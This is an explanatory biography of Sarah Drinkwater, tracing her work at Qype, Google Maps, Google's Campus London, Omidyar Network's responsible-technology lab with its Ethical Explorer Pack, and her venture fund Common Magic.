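# Sarah Drinkwater: a career from Google's Campus London to Omidyar Network and after

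## How did Sarah Drinkwater go from journalism to running Google's Campus London?

Sarah Drinkwater is a British community builder and investor. She worked as a journalist, then in community roles at the review site Qype and on Google Maps. From 2014 to 2018 she ran Campus London, Google's space for startups in east London. She then joined Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investor that Pierre and Pam Omidyar founded, and in 2023 launched a small venture fund, Common Magic.

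A startup is a young company that tries to grow quickly from a new product, often spending investors' money for years before it earns enough of its own. It raises that money in rounds, selling shares or a promise of later shares, which leaves the founders owning less of the company. Angel investors put their own money into very young companies, often in small amounts and before there is much to show. Pre-seed is the first round of outside investment and typically pays for a small team and a first version of the product. Seed is the second, and pays for finding customers and learning whether they stay. Venture capital funds, which invest other people's money, take part in both and dominate the larger rounds that follow. The boundaries are loose, so one company's pre-seed round may be bigger than another's seed round.

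Many founders get through their early months on money from "friends and family". Drinkwater thinks it absurd to treat that as a normal first step. She told Lewin (2019), in *Sarah Drinkwater*, that it is not an option for someone from a low-income background like hers. She was also the first in her family to go to university, and she linked her background to her strong feelings about access in an interview with Tepper (2020), *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide*. Much of her work at Google was also about access.

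### Journalism and Qype

Drinkwater grew up in the small English city of Worcester and moved to London to study. According to Lewin, she craved vintage clothes in Worcester but found others who shared her taste only when the internet arrived. Wee Birdy's style-guide interview *My Secret London with Sarah Drinkwater*, apparently from 2012, introduces her as a former vintage clothes buyer and journalist who had turned her hobby of exploring London into a job. She also blogged, not very regularly, at The Enchanted Hunters.

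Few details of Drinkwater's journalism are available. REMIX Summits' *Sarah Drinkwater*, a speaker biography from her time at Campus, lists features for British magazines and newspapers, including the Guardian and Glamour. UX London's later biography, *Sarah Drinkwater*, also mentions the Guardian, but this is weak confirmation because speakers normally supply these biographies themselves. Neither biography identifies a specific article or year.

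Drinkwater ran the UK community of Qype, a European site where people reviewed restaurants, shops and other places. The REMIX Summits biography also lists social media consulting for Nokia and Land Rover, with no dates.

Yelp, Qype's American rival, bought the site in October 2012. In an account of her career for the startup news site Maddyness, Drinkwater writes that she led community at Qype "until our exit to Yelp", meaning the sale. But she had probably left some months earlier. The Wee Birdy interview describes her as already working for Google, and it seems to date from that summer because it mentions a Bauhaus exhibition then on at the Barbican.

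### Volunteers on Google Maps

In 2012, Drinkwater was Google's community manager for Google Plus Local, the place listings that the company had tied to its social network. An online map depends on people who know a place and will write about it for free. Most users never write anything, so a community team looks for the few who do. It usually finds people who already post often, asks them for more, and brings them together at events. Keeping them takes longer because they are unpaid. The team answers their questions, passes their complaints to the engineers, and offers them some form of status, such as a badge or an early look at a new feature.

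Before moving to Campus, Drinkwater led a global team of community managers who encouraged local experts to contribute what they knew. CogX's *Sarah Drinkwater*, another speaker biography, credits her with both building and leading the team.

Later accounts call this work Local Guides, the better-known name of the Google Maps programme for volunteers who contribute reviews, photographs and corrections. According to the UX London biography, she launched the Local Guides team, and she writes in Maddyness that she "started and scaled" it. Starting the team is a narrower claim than inventing the programme. The REMIX Summits biography, written closer to the time, describes the community managers without using the Local Guides name. None of these accounts gives the size of the team or the number of volunteers during her time there, so the scale of the job is hard to judge.

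She also ran Women at Google, the company's internal network for female staff, in her region. She described it to Tepper as grassroots organising and a long-running side project.

### Campus for Mums

Campus for Mums taught new mothers how to start a company and let them bring their babies. DevelopHer's *Sarah Drinkwater*, a biography from her Campus years, calls it the UK's first baby-friendly startup school and says it launched before she became head of Campus.

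The format came from Israel. Sarig-Avraham (2013) recounts in *Campus for Moms* that the idea grew out of a conversation with Hilla Brenner, an entrepreneur who had raised $5 million while nine months pregnant. They reasoned that maternity leave is one of the few times when a woman can stop and think about her career. Google ran the first course at its Tel Aviv Campus with Yazamiyot, a network of Israeli women entrepreneurs. Over nine sessions, founders and investors taught finance, law, presentation skills and some technology in a room with mattresses, bean bags and a place to change nappies. Four participants gave birth during the course, and one returned within a week. At the end, the women presented their projects to venture capital funds. Drinkwater contributed the British version, and Grove (2014) reported in *Campus, coming to a tech community near you* that by October 2014 Google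 was trying the course at all its Campuses.

Sara Tateno, a co-founder of the children's activities site Happity, has said she was facing redundancy when she applied to Campus for Mums. The email offering her a place arrived on the day her son was born, and asked her to prepare a presentation for the course, which started the following week. She then took a bring-your-baby coding course and a twelve-week programming bootcamp, and launched Happity in south-east London in April 2017. It had 2,500 users within a month and later received £25,000 from an accelerator, a fixed-term programme that trains startups and often invests a little money in them. Campus for Mums was an early step towards the company, and her husband's parental leave and a year of her own research also came between the course and the launch.

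### What Google opened in 2012

Campus London occupied a seven-storey building on Bonhill Street, near the Old Street roundabout. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, opened it in March 2012. The government was involved from the start. Osborne recalled in *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer* that members of his team had gone to Silicon Valley in 2010 to tell Google's Eric Schmidt about Tech City, a plan to promote east London as a technology district, and that two years of joint work followed.

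Eze Vidra, an Israeli technology veteran, set up Campus for Google and was its first head. Google's stated aim was to help the startup scene grow. In *Let's fill London with startups*, Vidra (2012) put the internet's share of the British economy at eight per cent and promised that Campus would bring together the country's largest community of startups under one roof. Years later, in NBC DFW's *Google Closes Its Dedicated London Start-Up Space*, he said that Campus had run at a loss from the beginning and was never meant to bring in revenue.

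Google worked with four partners: Central Working, TechHub, Seedcamp and Springboard. Resident startups had workspace in the building and mentoring from Google staff. According to Dezeen's *Google Campus by Jump Studios*, other people could register and use the café and a co-working area on the lower ground floor. Campus held daily events and a regular speaker series, and Vidra invited investors, designers, lawyers and accountants as well as founders, hoping that chance meetings would turn into companies. Anyone could join, host an event for local entrepreneurs or attend a class for free, according to Google's *Celebrating five years of Campus, a home for startups*, but Grove writes of renting co-working space.

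Some startups outside the capital complained that the government was too focused on London, according to BBC News' *Google Campus opened by Chancellor George Osborne*.

In *Happy birthday Campus London*, Vidra (2013) counted more than 10,000 members, 100 resident companies, 850 events and 60,000 guests by the time Campus turned one. He also mentioned Women@Campus, an initiative bringing in more female entrepreneurs, so efforts to widen the membership had begun before Drinkwater arrived.

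### What Drinkwater changed

Drinkwater took over Campus London in 2014. A December 2014 event page (Startup Grind, 2014) describes her as running the global Campus programme, but Google's own posts do not support this. Mary Grove, director of the parent programme, Google for Entrepreneurs, announced the new Campuses that autumn, and Drinkwater still signed as head of Campus London in 2017.

Drinkwater later told Lewin that the London scene had plenty of good people in separate pockets, and that newcomers from the wrong background could feel they didn't belong. She set up networks for parents, people of colour and female founders, which Lewin thought was well before most of the industry paid those groups much attention. She also oversaw a broad programme of events and interviewed some of the bigger names herself, including Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind.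 Less famous speakers were harder to find at first. Drinkwater remembered a shortage of founders willing to share what they knew, but said Hiroki Takeuchi of the payments firm GoCardless always agreed.

The best-documented programme is Founders over 50. It began on 17 June 2015 as a pilot, one morning a week for six weeks, with sessions on business planning, communications and design, according to *Google launches programme for entrepreneurs aged 50 and over* (2015). Drinkwater explained the reasons for it in her HuffPost UK article *Founders Over 50 Showcase Their Startups at Campus London*. Her team kept meeting first-time founders of that age at events and in the basement café. She argued that they had contacts and years in business, and often enough income to fund a company themselves. She cited Kauffman Foundation data showing that 26 per cent of new American founders in 2014 were 55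 or over, up from 15 per cent in 1996. The participants partly set the syllabus, as the masterclasses covered skills they had said they lacked, and they also mentored one another. She counted nine participants, including Louise Chunn, a former magazine editor whose site matched therapists to clients, and the musician Graham Lyons, who turned his sheet-music library into a platform connecting composers with listeners.

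The same article reports that women made up 30 per cent of the Campus community, after what Drinkwater called a 9 per cent increase in a year. She did not specify whether she meant nine percentage points or 9 per cent growth in the number of women, which would be a much smaller change. She credited the increase to the female founders network and the baby-friendly school.

In April 2017 Google held its first London Demo Day, where startups pitched to investors at the company's King's Cross office. Drinkwater (2017) described the event the next day in *Google Demo Day*. Google's partner organisations and Campuses nominated dozens of startups, more than 100 others applied through an open call, and ten were chosen to pitch for four minutes each. Three were from London, and the rest came from cities including Riga, Barcelona and Stockholm. The audience chose Connecterra, an Amsterdam company applying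 machine learning to dairy farming, and the judges chose Kenzen of Zurich, which monitored health by analysing sweat. Drinkwater wrote that startups from earlier Demo Days in Silicon Valley had raised more than $121 million, often through contacts they made there.

Drinkwater has criticised Campus herself. In 2019, she told Lewin that the team had learned over time not to serve beer and pizza every night, but that most events still took place in the morning or evening, when parents could not come. Campus ran a parents' network and a startup school for mothers, but its regular schedule still excluded parents. Drinkwater also regretted giving too little thought to disability, and explained that a team misses such things unless it includes people who live with them.

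### Membership and effect

Nearly all the figures for Campus come from Google or its staff, and they cover different areas. Drinkwater wrote in HuffPost UK that the London community had 45,000 people in 2015. The 200,000 members Google reported for the fifth anniversary were spread across all six Campuses: London, Tel Aviv, Seoul, Madrid, Warsaw and São Paulo. *Celebrating 10 years of Google for Startups in the UK* (Krupinska, 2022), published a decade after the opening, gives totals for Google's whole British startup community, which extended beyond the Bonhill Street building.

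| Date or period | Area | Members or sign-ups | Jobs created | Money raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | London | 4,500 online sign-ups | – | – | Vidra |
| Spring 2013 | London | over 10,000 | – | – | Vidra |
| 2013 | London | – | over 570 | over $54 million | Grove |
| Summer 2015 | London | 45,000 | – | – | HuffPost UK |
| 2012 to 2017 | Worldwide | over 200,000 | over 11,000 | over $537 million | Google |
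| 2012 to 2022 | UK | – | over 24,000 | £358 million | Krupinska |

The job counts are hard to reconcile. Dividing money by jobs gives about $95,000 a job for London in 2013, $49,000 worldwide by 2017 and £15,000 for the UK by 2022. The ratio need not stay constant, since companies also hire out of revenue, but a spread that wide suggests that Google was counting different things at different times. None of the posts explains how Google counted jobs or compares Campus startups with similar ones that worked elsewhere, so they don't show how many of the jobs would have existed anyway.

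People's accounts support the same conclusion as Google's numbers and have the same gap. In the NBC DFW article, Vidra said that TransferWise and Revolut, both later worth over $1 billion, were among the companies that made their first public pitch or appearance on the Campus stage, though such an appearance is a small part of a company's history. Drinkwater recalled meeting uncertain founders in the café and running into them a year later with a team and funding. Some of those companies failed, she said, and their staff returned to the job market. Hannah Blake, who ran a podcast app and had no stake in Google's reputation, called Campus the heart and soul of the London scene. Recollections like hers are decent evidence that people met there and valued it, which was much of the purpose.

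Campus closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never reopened. Google announced the decision in June 2021 (Ali, 2021, *Google To Close London Campus Location*). The company argued that British startups now needed mentors and programmes they could reach from anywhere more than they needed one shared building. Rent was probably also a factor. The City of London owned the building, and Google had taken a ten-year lease in 2012 at £19.50 a square foot; rents in the area had since more than tripled, as CREtech reported. Google planned to reopen its other Campuses when conditions allowed. Drinkwater, by then at Omidyar Network, agreed with the closure. She wrote on her blog on the day of the announcement that London now had hundreds of co-working spaces and the country had dozens of accelerators.

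## What did she do at Omidyar Network?

Lewin reported that Drinkwater found her next job at an "unconference" in Hawaii, a gathering where the participants set the programme. By March 2019 she was director of the Tech and Society Solutions Lab at Omidyar Network, with funds to invest and a brief to change how technology companies behave.

### Grants and investments

Pierre and Pam Omidyar started a charitable foundation after eBay, the online marketplace Pierre founded, went public in 1998. They found ordinary philanthropy limiting. In 2004 they formed Omidyar Network as a limited liability company so they could invest in businesses with a social purpose as well as give money to nonprofits, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019).

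The company buys stakes in startups, and its foundation makes grants to nonprofits. Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president, calls this a "dual checkbook" in the Institute of Design's *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network* (2025). Someone worried about social media could therefore back a company building an alternative and also fund campaigners for tighter rules on existing platforms. By February 2019 the organisation had committed $1.4 billion to more than 700 recipients, roughly half as investments and half as grants.

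Drinkwater joined Omidyar Network soon after it changed direction. In 2018, under a new managing partner, Mike Kubzansky, the organisation began its first strategic review in ten years. Kubzansky called the 2016 American election a wake-up call about threats to democracy. After years of promoting the benefits of technology, the organisation now also wanted to offset the harm.

### The Lab under Goldman and Drinkwater

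According to Consumer Reports' *Anamitra Deb*, the Lab began inside a strategy team that Deb led. Paula Goldman, who had previously run Omidyar Network's impact investing (investment for social as well as financial return), led the Lab in 2018. Worth's *Paula Goldman* describes the Lab's aim as helping technologists get the most good out of technology and prevent, mitigate and correct the damage it does to society.

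Much of this work was funding or joining other people's projects. The Lab joined several foundations in funding independent research on Facebook's role in elections, as Omidyar Network explained while the company faced scrutiny in Washington. It also paid for an ethics toolkit described in Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech*. One exercise was "ethical risk sweeping", in which a team looks for moral problems before they arise. Goldman then left to become the first chief ethical and humane use officer at the software company Salesforce, starting on 7 January 2019.

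Drinkwater preferred the phrase "better business" to "ethics" and "responsibility", which she told Lewin were dry, finger-wagging words. She used it to cover everything from the diversity of a team to its choice of investors and the values it adopts early on. She planned for the Lab to make tools for product teams and to do "movement building", which meant getting people to talk about subjects such as digital identity and financial inclusion.

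Her title changed at least twice. She was director of the Lab in March 2019, and CogX lists her as "Director & Lead". Tepper reported in July 2020 that she had moved from London to San Francisco that January to serve as director of beneficial technology. The notes to EqualAI's podcast episode *What is 'Responsible AI' and why don't we have it?* list her as director of the Responsible Technology team, and Gall and Riggins, who interviewed her for another podcast, give a similar title. They discussed the Ethical Explorer with her, so this was probably her last title.

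It is less clear how much of the organisation's technology work she ran. Her biography on Push Conference's 2021 session page, *The Ethical Explorer*, says she "built up and led the responsible tech function". But the Consumer Reports biography lists Deb as managing director of Responsible Tech, which would normally be the more senior post. The two may have held these jobs at different times, or she may have led a team within his department.

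The date she left is also uncertain. The Push biography describes her Omidyar job in the past tense, so she had apparently left by the time it was written, but the undated podcast pages describe her as still in the job. The Push biography is the better guide, because podcast pages usually aren't updated after release.

### From Ethical OS to the Ethical Explorer Pack

The best-documented product of her time there grew out of Ethical OS, a free toolkit that the Lab and the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit forecasting organisation, released in August 2018. It had fourteen scenarios about the long-term effects of technology, a checklist of eight "risk zones" and seven strategies for avoiding trouble. Omidyar Network announced that nearly 20 companies, schools and startups, including Mozilla and the startup accelerator Techstars, were already piloting it. Goldman said it was inspired by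 industry standards for managing security risks.

Coyote Communications (2018) wanted the guide at all hackathons, events where programmers build something in a day or two. But it called it "really inexcusable" that the guide's section on inequality never mentioned access for disabled people.

Omidyar Network hired the design studio Artefact to turn the document into something people would keep on their desks. Artefact interviewed dozens of product owners, designers, educators and specialists. Hannah Hoffman of Artefact said in Cool Hunting's *Omidyar Network + Artefact’s “The Ethical Explorer Pack” Tech Toolkit* that people wanted a tool that suited different occasions, from a quick prompt in a daily meeting to a longer discussion before a launch.

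The Ethical Explorer Pack came out on 15 July 2020, free to download or order in print. In *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*, Drinkwater (2020) wrote that it was mainly for workers at startups and small or medium-sized technology companies, although testers had found it useful elsewhere. She was thinking of designers, engineers, product managers and founders who wanted to raise a concern but didn't know where to start.

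The pack contains a field guide, eight risk zone cards, a blank card for a team's own problem and stickers. According to Artefact's *The Ethical Explorer Pack*, the field guide has five activities for groups or individuals, and advice on starting a conversation and winning support inside a company. Each risk zone card has one guiding question and a set of more detailed ones. The table pairs the cards with the nearest zones in Ethical OS.

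| Ethical Explorer card | Guiding question | Nearest zone in Ethical OS |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | How will we protect privacy? | Surveillance state |
| Disinformation | How will we promote truth? | Truth, disinformation and propaganda |
| Exclusion | How will we enable equity? | Economic and asset inequalities |
| Algorithmic bias | How will we promote fairness? | Machine ethics and algorithmic biases |
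| Addiction | How will we promote healthier behaviours? | Addiction and the dopamine economy |
| Data control | How will we enable transparency? | Data control and monetisation |
| Bad actors | How will we promote civility? | Hateful and criminal actors |
| Outsized power | How will we promote choice? | None |

The main addition is outsized power, which covers companies that raise prices after buying their competitors or push staff to accept poor conditions. A team using the card has to consider whether it could make money without doing such things. The old zone on implicit trust and user understanding is gone, but the data control card still covers one part of it, user agreements that leave people little chance to negotiate or give informed consent.

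The complaint about disability seems to have had little effect on the cards. The exclusion card covers marginalised groups and people without access to technology, but the Arabic edition, *مناطق المخاطر التكنولوجية الثمانية* ("The Eight Technology Risk Zones"), does not name disability. This is odd because Drinkwater spoke at length about disabled users when she promoted the pack.

### One card in use

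A hypothetical company of 25 people makes software that ranks job applicants for care homes. The engineers trained it on old applications, marking the ones that managers had accepted. In a test on 1,000 applicants, the software recommends 300 for interview. A month before the launch, a product manager brings the algorithmic bias card to a planning meeting.

On the front of the card, in the Arabic edition, the writers call objective AI an illusion, because everyone has unconscious biases that affect algorithms. They add that more varied data will not solve the problem by itself. The questions on the back are in three groups, about where the team stands now, what may happen later and how to move forward.

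The first group starts with whether the technology could accidentally amplify existing biases. An engineer splits the test results by whether applicants have a gap in their employment history. Of the 600 without a gap, the software recommends 240, or 40 per cent. Of the 400 with one, it recommends 60, or 15 per cent. Many of these people, mostly women, had stopped work to look after children or parents. Managers had rarely hired people with gaps, and the software reproduced their choices. More applications from the same care homes would only repeat the pattern.

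The engineer removes the gaps from the data, retrains the software and runs the test again. It now recommends 200 of the 600 (33 per cent) and 100 of the 400 (25 per cent). Part of the difference remains, because other details, such as the length of an applicant's last job, carry some of the same information.

Next the team discusses how to monitor results and what to do for anyone the software has treated unfairly. One engineer agrees to compare the rates every month. If the difference grows, a person will reread the applications that the software ranked low. Finally, the team discusses what expertise it lacks. Nobody knows employment law or has worked in a care home, so they decide to pay a lawyer and two experienced carers to review the system.

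The card prompted a useful check, but the team had to work out everything else. It includes no statistical test or figure for an acceptable difference. Whether 33 against 25 per cent is fair depends partly on whether the remaining difference is related to how well people do the job, and the team would need evidence of that. The card is also little help if the chief executive refuses to delay the launch.

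### Her case for responsible technology

Drinkwater told Tepper that people often feel they need a PhD to discuss subjects like addiction or exclusion. Much of the debate had been among academics, and technology workers found it hard to see themselves in it. She compared responsibility to a muscle that gets stronger with practice. No team would settle a subject like addiction in one conversation, so the pack was meant to start a habit. She similarly told Cool Hunting that the cards help workers question their decisions rather than tell them what to do.

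Her business argument was that boards, journalists and recruits would all ask about a company's values. She thought "talent risk", the danger of losing good staff or failing to hire them, was a very practical way to introduce the subject. She named Glitch and Buffer as companies people really wanted to work for. As a customer, she was drawn to the grocery delivery company Dumpling because it promised to treat its shoppers well.

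These examples show that a good reputation can attract people, but she gave no figures for staff who left over ethics or customers who switched. Talent risk also depends on the job market, because engineers can make a manager listen when they have other offers but probably not when they fear redundancy.

She did not expect discussion to fix the largest companies. "I think scale and size is the source of many of our problems," she said, and she wanted clear regulation for companies whose business models harmed users and democracy. This approach is sensible because a company that earns billions from a harmful feature has a strong reason to keep it, whereas a small team can still change its product easily after a good discussion.

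She wanted startups to have different ownership and grow more slowly. She criticised "blitzscaling" (growing as fast as possible, even at a heavy loss, to beat rivals to a market). She was enthusiastic about bootstrapping, where a company grows on its own revenue, and admired the software firm Basecamp for supporting itself. She also expected cooperatives to become a major trend among young companies, and cited Savvy Cooperative, which had raised money from independent venture investors. Ownership matters here because founders who have promised investors very fast growth are less free to drop a profitable but harmful feature.

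When asked which companies she admired, Drinkwater struggled to name a dominant one that had done well. She thought many companies were afraid to talk about their efforts in case they got something wrong the next day. She also talked with Gall and Riggins about the limits of corporations and universities as the institutions that shape technology, and about how storytelling can give people back some sense that they can change things.

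### The criticism of ethics toolkits

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill asked what kind of work AI ethics toolkits expect people to do, and whether the toolkits help people do it. In May and June 2021 they followed references in recent research and searched Google for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit", as a worker looking for help might. They found 57 candidates and kept 27, dropping classroom materials, toolkits unrelated to AI and some that few people seemed to use. Sixteen of the 27 came from technology companies. Eleven included open-source code, and only two were cards.

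Each of the three researchers read a third of the toolkits closely, noting how the makers wrote about ethics, whom they expected to use the toolkit, what work it would take and what they said about the workplace. The researchers then sorted the extracts into themes together. The sample included neither Ethical OS nor the Ethical Explorer Pack, so the findings apply to Omidyar Network's toolkits only by comparison.

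Wong and colleagues found that most toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when their makers also called fairness a social problem. This criticism does not apply to the Ethical Explorer Pack, which anyone on a team can use without code.

A better fit is the finding that many toolkit makers urged companies to consult the people their products affect but gave little advice on how to find them or what influence to give them. The exclusion card prompts a team to consider which missing points of view would matter, but has no method for reaching the people who hold them.

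The most serious criticism was about power. Many toolkits relied on reflection or team discussion, as if a worker who spots a problem can get the product changed, when colleagues may disagree or managers may care more about the deadline. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, had resources for organising at work. Drinkwater and her designers had considered part of this problem. The field guide covers winning support, and she acknowledges in her launch post that leading such discussions can be intimidating. But winning support mostly means persuading people who are free to say no. She told Tepper she was excited by the growing interest in worker power, yet none of the eight cards deals with unions or other forms of collective pressure, which Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support.

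They called their study's sample small and possibly unrepresentative, and it was only in English. They also studied what the makers had written and did not watch teams at work, so a good manager may get more out of a toolkit than its text suggests.

### Who used it

Cool Hunting reported that thousands of people had downloaded or ordered the pack. In April 2021 the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2021) put it in the "Trial" category of its Technology Radar, a regular guide to tools and methods, and wrote that its staff had used it to have "some productive conversations".

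Drinkwater's modest test of success was whether engineers and product managers who had never thought about these subjects would start asking questions. The Thoughtworks comment is some evidence that they did, though it comes from one company that was already interested. Neither the comment nor the download figure shows that anyone changed a product.

Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2023) criticized many similar decks for sorting their cards by category and doing little to guide people through ideas that need some thought beforehand. The Ethical Explorer cards are also sorted by category, but the three groups of questions and the field guide give users more guidance.

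### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

The Lab also tried to reach programmers before they had jobs. In October 2018, under Goldman, Omidyar Network launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge with Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. They wanted to add ethics to ordinary computer science courses at American universities and colleges.

Omidyar Network announced that the funders gave $2.47 million to 17 projects in the first stage. Each winner could receive up to $150,000 to develop and pilot an idea, then compete for up to $200,000 to spread it. The full budget was up to $3.5 million. At Georgia Tech, students would play roles in debates about technologies such as facial recognition. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, "red teams" would look for ways student projects could harm society.

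After four years, the Mozilla Foundation counted more than 100 classes and more than 15,000 students. Puzzlingly, the same article gives a figure of 20,000 students for Berkeley alone. Perhaps that figure includes students in large courses that used only a little of the new material. Harvard had made more than 100 teaching modules for over 40 courses. The funders later extended the programme to Kenya and India.

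The counts show that the material reached classrooms, and some grantees studied what students learned. The Maryland researchers found that first-year students noticed risks linked to race and gender but struggled to decide who was responsible for them or what to do. Over time, students mostly remembered the ethical questions closest to their own identity. The programme also helped fund *This Applies to the Real World* (2023), a study of students' views on ethics in a programming assignment.

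Yoav Schlesinger of the Lab and Kathy Pham, a Mozilla fellow, led the challenge. Neither Omidyar Network's announcement nor Mozilla's account of the results mentions Drinkwater. She ran the Lab for part of this period, but that is not enough to credit her with the programme.

### The organisations she backed

The Push biography lists New Public, Zebras Unite and the Center for Humane Technology as investments from her time at Omidyar Network. It gives no sums or dates, and some or all of the three may have been grants, which Omidyar Network also makes.

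New Public is a nonprofit that works on healthier online public spaces, a subject close to Drinkwater's earlier career in online communities. Zebras Unite supports founders who want to build a profitable company that also does some good rather than chase a billion-dollar valuation, which fits her argument for other kinds of ownership and growth. The Center for Humane Technology, co-founded by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, campaigns for technology that serves people's interests. It was already a partner of the Lab in August 2018, when Goldman was in charge, so Drinkwater continued an existing relationship.

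Omidyar Network has since turned much of its attention to AI. In May 2025, Deb spoke of funding groups such as the AI Now Institute and argued that the risks of AI companions outweigh the benefits for under-18s. Omidyar Network's *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future* (2025) concludes that backing entrepreneurs is not enough to change whole systems and that society must choose to govern digital technology.

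## What has she done since, and which public roles and recognitions are on record?

By 2020 Drinkwater was also investing in startups. A directory of women's health technology lists her as an "Atomico Angel" for 2020–2021, part of a scheme in which the London venture firm Atomico gave selected people money to invest. She was looking for very young companies in women's health, city living and very small businesses, and for products that their users help direct. In 2023 she started a fund, Common Magic, focused on products of that last kind.

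### From angel investor to solo general partner

Drinkwater invested very small sums as an angel. She wrote in Maddyness in 2024 that the best founders can choose their investors, so she needed to give them another reason to take her money. She offered advice on building a community and, as a former journalist, on how a company explains itself. After about 40 investments, she concluded that many more companies would use community to get noticed and stay close to customers, and that a small fund with experience of this work could find them early. She gave up her American green card and moved back from Silicon Valley to London to start such a fund.

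A solo general partner raises money from outside investors (limited partners), then chooses the startups and manages the investments alone. Klein (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, places solo general partners between angels and venture firms. They have more to invest than most angels and can decide faster than a larger firm. Klein was writing for Creandum, a venture firm that had invested alongside Common Magic in one company, so her enthusiasm partly reflects that shared investment.

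The manager's pay is uncertain. Venture funds commonly charge their limited partners about 2 per cent of the fund each year. At that rate, a £10 million fund would have £200,000 a year for the manager's salary, lawyers, accountants and travel. The manager also takes a share of any profit, often 20 per cent, but startups usually need many years to produce one. According to VC Breakfast Club's *12 Micro-Funds You Need to Know*, many solo general partners live frugally in the meantime, and several have struggled to reach their fundraising targets.

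A solo manager also has no partners to argue against a bad idea. Drinkwater writes a memo for each investment, partly to find out what she thinks. She told the newsletter Chief Word Officer that she starts with her assumptions about the wider world, then turns to the company and the risk she is taking on it. She was surprised to learn that many tiny funds write no memos. She can check her reasoning against the memos later, though nobody else has to agree before she invests.

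### How much she raised

Drinkwater had raised a third of her new fund's £10 million target when she discussed it on a podcast in June 2023. She planned to invest in 30 to 35 pre-seed and seed startups in Europe and the US, according to Tech.eu's *Moving at angel speed without the traditional VC formality*. The episode notes also mention an eye infection, 50 hours a week of pitching and nobody saying yes. She later said in Maddyness that she had raised "at the bottom of the fundraising market".

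The final size of the fund is unclear. F4 Fund's *Common Magic*, an investor profile from August 2026, treats the first fund as raised but gives no total, and Drinkwater gives none in her Maddyness or Chief Word Officer interviews. Her cheque sizes, which Klein puts at £100,000 to £400,000 and VC Breakfast Club at £100,000 to £150,000, do not settle the matter. At £150,000 each, the planned 35 investments would take £5.25 million, much less than £10 million.

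Common Magic is small. An undated job advert calls it a "microfund" looking for a part-time fellow, ideally a student, to act as Drinkwater's right hand.

F4 Fund reports that in December 2024 she wrote that she was planning a second fund for 2026. In the Chief Word Officer interview, from about September 2025, she mentioned talking to many limited partners, which fits that plan. In August 2026 F4 Fund still described her as investing from the first fund.

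### Community as protection from competitors

According to a copy of Common Magic's website, the fund invests where "the ecosystem or community around the product is the moat", the investors' term for whatever makes a company hard to compete with. The well-known companies Drinkwater gives as examples are the design software Figma, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. A competitor could copy all of GitHub's features, but its site would open without the projects that programmers already keep on GitHub.

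Ellipsus, a Berlin company in her portfolio, is a smaller example. Drinkwater calls it "GitHub for writers". Fan fiction authors use it to write together, credit one another and publish. An author who switched to a competitor with the same editing software would have to persuade her co-authors to switch too, and each new author on Ellipsus makes that harder. Drinkwater told Chief Word Officer that the company had a huge volume of users who could not find what they needed in Google Docs, Notion or any AI-first tool, but she gave no figure.

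Members of a community can also leave together if its owner treats them badly. Drinkwater seems to have thought about this, because the hosts of the podcast *Leveraging Digital Communities as an Investment Strategy* credit her with making a strong case for aligning investors' returns with the health and growth of the community. Her argument follows from her earlier criticism of companies that grow at any cost. A founder who has to squeeze users to satisfy investors may destroy the community that kept competitors away.

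The theory doesn't limit her to one industry, and her angel investments ranged from developer tools to cryptocurrency infrastructure and consumer health subscriptions. They shared "bottom-up" growth, in which individual users adopt a product first and later bring in others or their employers. She told Maddyness that she rarely invested in consumer social networks or hardware because she was not the right fit for them. Common Magic nevertheless joined a £5.1 million round in June 2025 for AUAR, which makes construction robots for timber housing.

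Drinkwater tells founders that because she will not write the largest cheque in a round, she expects to be useful. Her fund's website carries three testimonials about her help. Alice Pelton of The Lowdown, a women's health company, credits her with finding job candidates and investors. The founders of Odin, a platform for investing in groups, describe her work on their fundraising materials. Rémi Louf of the AI company dottxt praises her honest feedback. A fund naturally chooses its happiest founders for its website, but the first two testimonials name specific help.

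### How many companies she has backed

As of November 2026, Tech.eu's *Common Magic* recorded eight European companies in eight funding rounds since 2024, worth €40 million in total. The companies are GoodFit, dottxt, AUAR, Bounti, Modern Relay, Embedd, trail and Those Beyond. Four are British, two German, one French and one Spanish.

The €40 million is the total from all investors in those rounds. Common Magic's own share is not public, but eight cheques at the top of Klein's range would come to £3.2 million, less than a tenth of the total. The number of rounds is also slightly off, because Tech.eu counts dottxt's $11.9 million as one deal, although the company raised it in two rounds.

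Other counts differ because they cover different things.

| Investments | Date | Source | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Undated | Common Magic | The fund, in Europe |
| 10 | June 2024 | Klein | The fund, all unannounced |
| 11 | 2024 | Maddyness | The fund, including three companies she had already backed as an angel |
| About 40 | 2024 | Maddyness | Angel investments |
| At least 13 | August 2026 | F4 Fund | The fund, including five undisclosed companies |
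| 8 | November 2026 | Tech.eu | European companies with rounds on Tech.eu's record |
| 68 | Undated | Odin | Apparently angel and fund investments together |

The largest number comes from the notes to a podcast by Odin, one of the companies she backed as an angel. The episode is probably from 2025 or later, because the notes mention "vibe-coding" (having AI write software from a plain description), a term that spread that year. If 40 of the 68 were angel investments, about 28 would belong to the fund, close to the 30 to 35 she had planned. That is only an estimate, since companies she backed both as an angel and through the fund may be counted twice.

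F4 Fund also credits her with joining two larger rounds missing from Tech.eu's list: $20 million for Kadence, which makes workplace management software, and $22.75 million for Ethos, an AI-powered network of experts. The fund's profile of her warrants some caution because it places her responsible technology work at Google instead of Omidyar Network and lists Kurrent, a database company, under healthcare.

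### The AI companies

AI infrastructure was one of the fund's main interests by June 2024, according to Klein. The investment closest to Drinkwater's work at Omidyar Network came the following month. The Munich startup trail raised €1.45 million in a pre-seed round led by CapitalT, with Mozilla Ventures and Common Magic among the other investors, according to Tech.eu's *trail secures €1.45M pre-seed funding to enable trustworthy AI systems* (2024).

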